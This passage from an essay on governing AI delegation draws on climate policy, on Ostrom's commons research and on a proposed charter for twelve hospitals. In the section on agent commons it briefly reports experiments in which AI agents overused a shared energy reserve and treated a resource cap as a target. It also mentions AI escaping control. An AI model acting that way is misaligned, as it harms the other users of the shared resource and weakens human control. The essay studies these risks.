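The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared fossil-fuel companies to machines that pursue a badly chosen objective, with people as their components. A company can harm the world in this way even when its equipment works perfectly and its employees do their jobs. Climate change therefore strongly supports the claim that individual competence doesn't ensure collective control. As in the review game, faithful AI advisers would leave every number in the treaty table unchanged.

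This supports the analogy only to the extent that the harm from delegating to AI is spread widely, as the harm from carbon emissions is. A hospital that relies too heavily on AI mostly harms its own patients and may lose them to a rival. If most of the harm is like this, excessive delegation will correct itself, unlike emissions. But if the harm consists of effects such as weaker elections, a shrinking supply of experts or markets that fail all at once, each delegator bears only a small part of it. Which kind of harm is more common probably depends on the kind of decision.

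Emissions are also much easier to measure than delegation to AI. As Agarwala and Tol note, a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, so negotiators can add up countries' emissions and divide the required cuts. Atmospheric measurements can also reveal cheating. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell again. Delegation has no natural unit, since a thousand unreviewed spam filters may matter less than one benefits office where no one reviews the AI's decisions.

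Another difference is that a country that misses its 2030 emissions target still has its voters, engineers and tax revenue when it tries again in 2035. Burning coal makes people less able to stop only through the lobbying power it gives coal companies. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, delegating to AI reduces the income, skills and bargaining power that people would need to reverse it. In one respect, though, delegation is easier to undo than emissions. A firm can take a decision back from an AI tomorrow if it has kept people who know how to make it, whereas switching off a power station doesn't remove the CO2 it has already emitted.

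AI agents, unlike coal, might help draft treaties and check whether countries comply with them. They might also find cheaper alternatives, as engineers did with solar panels. This is the best reason to expect people to handle AI better than they have handled the climate. But better drafting and monitoring wouldn't remove the 1.5 that a country gains by leaving a four-country treaty.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, raised a different objection to the comparison. He told Reuters in 2023 that it is easy to say what people should do about climate change, which is to stop burning carbon, but that it isn't at all clear what they should do about AI. In 2024 he, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers noted that the world took decades to confront climate change and warned that it may not have that long with AI. Hinton's objection is fair for AI that might escape human control. It is weaker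 for faithful AI, because people could in principle name a remedy, which is to reserve certain decisions for humans. The difficulty would then be getting everyone to adopt it, as it is with climate change.

### Lost control or slow control

Chin and colleagues count people as in control only if they can reliably achieve the goals they set. By that standard, governments did not control whether warming stayed below 1.5°C. They set the goal in 2015 and had the technical means to pursue it, but missed it.

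They have since revised the 1.5°C goal. Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* quotes UNEP's statement that it "must now be approached from above". Replacing a failed goal with an attainable one is part of being in control, but the revised goal may not be attainable. It requires people to remove about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century. New removal technologies currently remove about 2 million tonnes a year, which offsets less than 30 minutes of annual fossil emissions. At that rate, removing the full amount would take almost 150,000 years. Planting trees removes far more, though deforestation still releases about twice as much as the new forests absorb.

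Humanity's influence over climate change could be called slow control, because policy does affect the outcome. Projected warming has fallen by more than a degree in a decade, and governments that want faster cuts know how to get them. Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote UNEP's report, says that countries have postponed cuts for decades but can still meet the Paris goals, according to Shah (2026), in *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap*.

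Both descriptions can be right, because people have slow and expensive control over how warm the planet is in 2100 but less control over what happens before then. Dawn reports that warming of 1.5°C would destroy at least 70% of coral reefs and 2°C would destroy 99%. A return to 1.5°C after a long overshoot may therefore come too late for many reefs. Chin and colleagues accordingly count well-aimed action at the wrong time as a failure of the control loop.

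## Commons research and the rules for delegating to AI

Governments have only slow and costly control over the climate, but some villages have looked after a shared pasture, forest or irrigation canal for centuries. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, spent decades studying how they do it. Her findings count against Hardin's view that people who freely share a resource will ruin it, and against the idea that only a government can stop them.

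### Villages that make their own rules

The Swiss village of Törbel has a shared summer pasture in the Alps. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes a 1517 rule that nobody may send more cows there than they can feed through the winter. Each family gets its winter feed from its own meadows, so its hay limits how many cows it can send. Nobody has to work out how much grass the pasture can spare, and anyone can count the cows. A local official fines families that send too many and has a reason to check because he keeps half of each fine.

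Fishing communities also tend to choose rules that are easy to check. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) discusses 33 groups of coastal fishers that had made their own rules. All of them controlled who could fish where, but none limited the catch to an estimate of what the fishery could sustain, the rule policy analysts recommend most often.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) describes two forests in Nepal. The people who used Jylachitti forest hired two guards, paid them with a contribution from every household and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, the municipality banned villagers from taking anything from the forest, even leaf litter for animal bedding and fallen twigs for firewood. The authorities paid the guards, and villagers had no part in supervising them. Few people obeyed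 the ban, and overuse was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

Two forests are weak evidence, but larger comparisons point the same way. In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom (2010) reports that among 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, those run by farmers produced more rice, distributed water more fairly and had better-maintained canals than those run by government agencies. But farmers may have taken charge mainly where cooperation was already easy, and Ostrom also acknowledges that some communities never solve their commons problems.

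Elinor Ostrom objected to treating every commons problem as a prisoner's dilemma. She points out in *Beyond Markets and States* (2009) that investigators keep the prisoners apart so that they can't talk. But people who share a pasture can meet and change the rules.

### Talking and fining in the laboratory

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested how much talking and punishment help. In each round, eight people received tokens that they could invest in a shared pool or elsewhere. A token elsewhere always earned 5 cents. A token in the pool earned $23 - X/4$ cents, where $X$ was the total number of tokens in the pool, so each extra token lowered everyone's return. Compared with leaving the pool alone, the group gained

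$$G(X) = X\left(18 - \frac{X}{4}\right)$$

cents per round. The gain is largest at 36 tokens, where it is 324 cents. But if the other seven players invest 8 tokens each, a player who cares only about their own earnings also does best to invest 8. The total is then 64 tokens and the gain only 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum. At 72 tokens the gain disappears.

Some groups had 10 tokens per player and others had 25, which let them do more damage. Ostrom's later summaries give the average share of the maximum gain that groups achieved:

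| What players could do | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Decide without talking | 37% | −3% |
| Talk before every round | nearly 100% | 62% |
| Fine one another without talking | not tested | 39%, before the cost of fining |
| Talk once, then fine one another | not tested | 85% (69% after costs) |
| Agree on their own limit and fines | not tested | 93% (about 90% after fines) |

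Standard game theory predicted that talking would change nothing, because nobody could enforce a promise. Yet players with 25 tokens broke their promises only 13% of the time, and those with 10 tokens only 5%. Players scolded offenders they couldn't identify, with complaints such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and this was often enough to make the offender comply again. Fines worked badly without discussion. Players spent so much on them that the cost wiped out the gain, and a few seem to have fined cautious investors out of revenge.

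The 93% comes from only four groups. Two others had the same chance to write an agreement but didn't, and they achieved 56%. Since the groups chose whether to write one, the four that did may have been more cooperative from the start.

Ostrom also describes an experiment in ten Colombian villages, where people decided how much time to spend harvesting from an imaginary forest. In five villages they could talk to each other, while in the other five they faced an official limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. Villagers under the official limit took more than those who could talk. This is good evidence against rules that a distant authority rarely enforces, but it doesn't show that well-enforced government rules fail.

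AI delegates can't always talk to each other either. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, four agents drew on a shared energy reserve, and each could see the reserve and its own meter but not the others' situation. The agents overused the reserve, in conditions that resemble the silent version of Ostrom's game. Letting delegates talk might help them as much as it helped people, but people kept their promises partly because they thought it wrong to break them. An AI that faithfully serves a principal who would gain by breaking a promise might not have that scruple, so agreements between delegates may need stronger enforcement than agreements between people.

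### The eight principles and how well they hold up

Ostrom first hoped to find specific rules that successful communities had in common. But the rules varied so much from place to place that she looked for broader regularities instead, and identified eight *design principles*.

Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of these principles and coded 77 individual cases. A case counts for a principle if the community followed it and succeeded, or didn't follow it and failed. They split three of the principles in two:

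| Principle | Cases for | Cases against |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 29 | 13 |
| 2a. Rules suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| 2b. Those who benefit more contribute more | 20 | 2 |
| 3. Most people affected can help change the rules | 36 | 13 |
| 4a. Someone monitors the users and the resource | 50 | 13 |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
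| 5. Penalties start low and rise with repeated or serious offences | 25 | 11 |
| 6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 32 | 10 |
| 7. Governments respect users' right to make rules | 35 | 16 |
| 8. Larger resources have several levels of organization | 34 | 17 |

Every principle has at least twice as many cases for it as against it. The best supported is that monitors should answer to the users. The least supported is organization at several levels, which 13 of the 20 failed communities also had.

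The figures don't show that adopting a principle causes success. One study of 95 Indian forests found that forests with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble. The principles may also depend on one another, so *Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons* (2016) examined combinations of them in 69 cases. Cox and colleagues recommend treating the principles as factors that make success more likely, not as a blueprint.

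### What people share when they delegate to AI

In Ostrom's definition, a *common-pool resource* is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one person takes from it is no longer available to others. Before applying her principles to AI, we need to identify the shared resource.

The best candidate for a commons here is the supply of people who can make decisions well without AI. Twelve hospitals in one region might all use faithful AI to read X-rays and other scans. If one of them stops training radiologists, it can hire from its neighbours, but every radiologist it hires is one fewer for the rest. The supply renews slowly, like a forest. If the hospitals employ 120 radiologists with thirty-year careers, they have to train four a year between them to keep the number steady. Skills can also fade with disuse, as may have happened to the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study.

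Workers' bargaining leverage fits the commons model less well. Each employer that replaces staff with AI slightly weakens workers everywhere, so leverage can be depleted like a shared pasture. But herdsmen protect the grass because their own cows eat it, while employers may be glad to see their workers' leverage disappear. An agreement among hospital managers, for example, would be a poor way to protect nurses' leverage unless nurses or voters had a say in it.

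Information, such as a medical database, is closer to a public good, but people can still spoil it by filling it with errors. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the shared memory of a group of AI agents as a commons of this kind, with rules about who may add information to the lasting record and on what evidence. Hospitals would need similar rules if AI-written reports went into the records that doctors and future AI systems learn from.

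### A charter for twelve hospitals

The twelve hospitals could sign a charter to protect their supply of skilled radiologists. Under it, a doctor would read one scan in ten before seeing the AI's opinion, and only a doctor could decide against an operation. Each hospital would also help train new radiologists.

The charter's boundaries would be a list of member hospitals and a register of doctors who had recently passed a reading test without AI. A registrar working for all twelve hospitals could keep both up to date. It would be harder to set a boundary for what counts as a doctor's decision. A radiologist who approves 200 AI readings an hour spends 18 seconds on each, and it is doubtful that the radiologist is deciding anything.

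Rules that suited local conditions might let a small rural hospital act on the AI's reading at night and have a doctor check it in the morning. A hospital that handled 30% of the scans would pay for 30% of the training, and the registrar could check this against its accounts. In New Mexico's Taos Valley, irrigators normally share water according to how much land they own, but in a drought they make sure everyone has enough to survive. The hospitals could similarly relax their quotas in an epidemic while keeping a minimum. But because AI changes faster than a canal system, a list of decisions it handles badly may be out of date within months.

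Doctors, nurses and managers could vote on the rules every year, and an outside official could check the count. Patients would need votes too, because they bear most of the risk in a hospital, whereas in a fishing village the people who make the rules also live with the results. Cox and colleagues report a worry that powerful people can take over a process that looks participatory, and the largest hospital might do so here.

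Monitoring would take some ingenuity. In one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers water one section of land at a time, so their neighbours can see what they take, but nobody can see whether a radiologist has really looked at a scan. If the software hid the AI's reading until the doctor had entered their own, each doctor's ordinary work would leave a record of their own judgment that others could check. Inspectors elected by staff and patients would examine samples of these records, and yearly tests without AI would show whether doctors' skills were declining. The charter would have to guarantee the inspectors access to the records.

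For a first offence, the inspectors would send a hospital a private warning. If the hospital kept offending, they would publish its name and then make it pay for extra trainees. As a last resort, the members could vote to stop lending it doctors. Gradual penalties suit offenders who do a little harm at a time, but a badly configured AI system could misread thousands of scans before the inspectors sent their first warning, so the charter would also need a way to stop such a system automatically.

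A panel of a doctor, a patient and an engineer from outside the hospitals involved could settle disputes within a week. It might decide whether letting AI rank patients in a queue counts as handing over a decision. It would publish its reasons so that members could check that it treated them alike. It couldn't bind the AI's developer, which might be on another continent.

The government would have to recognize the charter, since competing hospitals that agreed on how much to automate might otherwise break competition law. The hospitals might also use the charter to keep their prices high, so the competition authority would have to monitor what they charge. The hospitals would have less freedom than many fishing villages, because governments already regulate medicine in detail.

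The charter would be one level among several. Hospitals could add their own rules for each ward, and national law could reserve a few decisions for doctors. Each level could audit the one below. But no authority at the top can decide how far hospitals around the world may rely on AI.

### AI agents with a commons of their own

Most of the recent work that applies Ostrom's ideas to AI concerns AI agents that share resources, not people who share control over AI. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Truong, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the tools, computing power and decision-making authority that agents share as "artificial commons". They want researchers to test groups of agents together with their rules, monitoring, penalties and ways of repairing damage from offences. Simply adding more punishment could set off chains of retaliation,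 so they want penalties to be understandable, proportionate and reversible.

Truong and colleagues set out a research agenda and don't yet show which rules work. They also argue that humans should have a say in the values built into these institutions as long as humans bear the consequences, even if AI becomes able to run the institutions itself.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent instructed to respect a shared resource soon loses out to agents without such instructions. They therefore want the shared system to enforce limits on use, and cite monitoring, quotas and graduated penalties as conditions that have sustained commons in the past. *Institutional AI* (2026) likewise proposes explicit, enforceable rules outside the models.

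Experiments hint at how to design such rules. In *SCARCE* (2026), AI coding agents that bid for time formed coalitions and returned favours only when they had lasting memory. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) had four agents share 100 units of computing power, with a cap of 30 on each request. Self-interested agents that needed less than 30 became 2.7 percentage points more likely to request exactly 30 when they learned about the cap. The effect is small, but hospitals might likewise treat the charter's minimum of one scan in ten as a target.

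Penalties that work on people may not work on AI agents. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, notes that some agents remember nothing between sessions, so the threat of a penalty may not deter them. Its penalties therefore also limit what an agent can do and alert the people who run it. The hospital example avoids this problem because the penalties fall on the hospitals, which retain a memory of them.

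*Governance by Design* (2026) compares Ostrom's eight principles with a sociological checklist of sixteen functions that a society of agents needs. The principles cover eight of the functions, but none of those that maintain shared values. This matters if AI can change what people want, because a community could follow every principle while its members gradually stopped caring about the shared resource.

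*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers how communities could govern data, models and computing power through trusts and cooperatives. If the twelve hospitals owned their AI system this way, they would depend less on a distant supplier.

### Small villages and a worldwide technology

Törbel had a few hundred residents, one pasture and a rule that lasted for centuries, whereas AI spreads across the world and changes every few months. Cox and colleagues can't say whether the principles work on a larger scale, because their review covered only communities. They find it plausible that some would, including fair cost-sharing and cheap ways to settle disputes.

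In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999) count large resources that depend on international cooperation among the hardest to manage. Faster change makes it harder to learn from experience, and a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. People who ruined a local resource could sometimes move elsewhere, but there is only one planet to experiment on.

Her answer was *polycentric governance*, in which many decision-making centres operate at different levels and none is in charge of everything. Local groups try out different rules, so if one region's hospital charter fails, another's may succeed. Larger bodies settle disputes between groups, gather scientific knowledge, check on local groups and regulate global resources. Krier cites her to support bottom-up bargaining, but she also wanted these larger bodies.

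Ostrom found support for this mixture in a study of policing in 80 American metropolitan areas. The most efficient police departments did better in areas with many departments but only a few providers of services such as crime laboratories. Oversight of AI could work similarly, with hospitals deciding which scans a doctor must read while a national laboratory tests the AI systems for everyone.

This largely answers the objection for decisions that people make locally, such as whether a doctor checks a scan. It works less well for the release of a new AI model, which can reach every region on the same day. Regions that use the same model share its flaws, so comparing them may not reveal what went wrong. Ostrom's local groups could also usually turn to courts and legislatures above them, but the global equivalents are much weaker. Organization at several levels, the principle that matters most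 for reaching a global scale, also has the weakest support in Cox and colleagues' review.

Groups can make rules faster than they can learn whether those rules work. Ostrom's laboratory groups agreed on limits and fines within an experiment, and AI advisers could help larger groups draft rules quickly. But the hospitals would need years to find out whether their charter was preserving doctors' skills.

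Outsiders can also undercut local rules. In the 1990s, people from outside the traditional fishing communities began to compete for the fish and shrimp of Chilika Lake in India. The conflict turned violent, and in 1999 four community members were shot. Markets can have a similar effect without violence. Cox and colleagues cite a study from Papua New Guinea suggesting that communities close to markets had overfished their most valuable species.

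The hospitals could lose business in the same way. Suppose the charter raises the price of a scan from $40 to $44, and an online company with no radiologists charges $38. If insurers switch to the company, the hospitals lose the money that pays for training. The company may still send its difficult scans to the hospitals' doctors, and so benefit from skills it doesn't help maintain.

Successful commons usually exclude such outsiders. Of the 33 fishing groups that made their own rules, 30 admitted only people who lived nearby, and Törbel gave no grazing rights to foreigners who bought land there. A government could protect the hospitals by requiring insurers to pay only for scans read under an approved charter. But a country that wants people to make its military decisions has no similar way to exclude a rival that delegates its own to AI.
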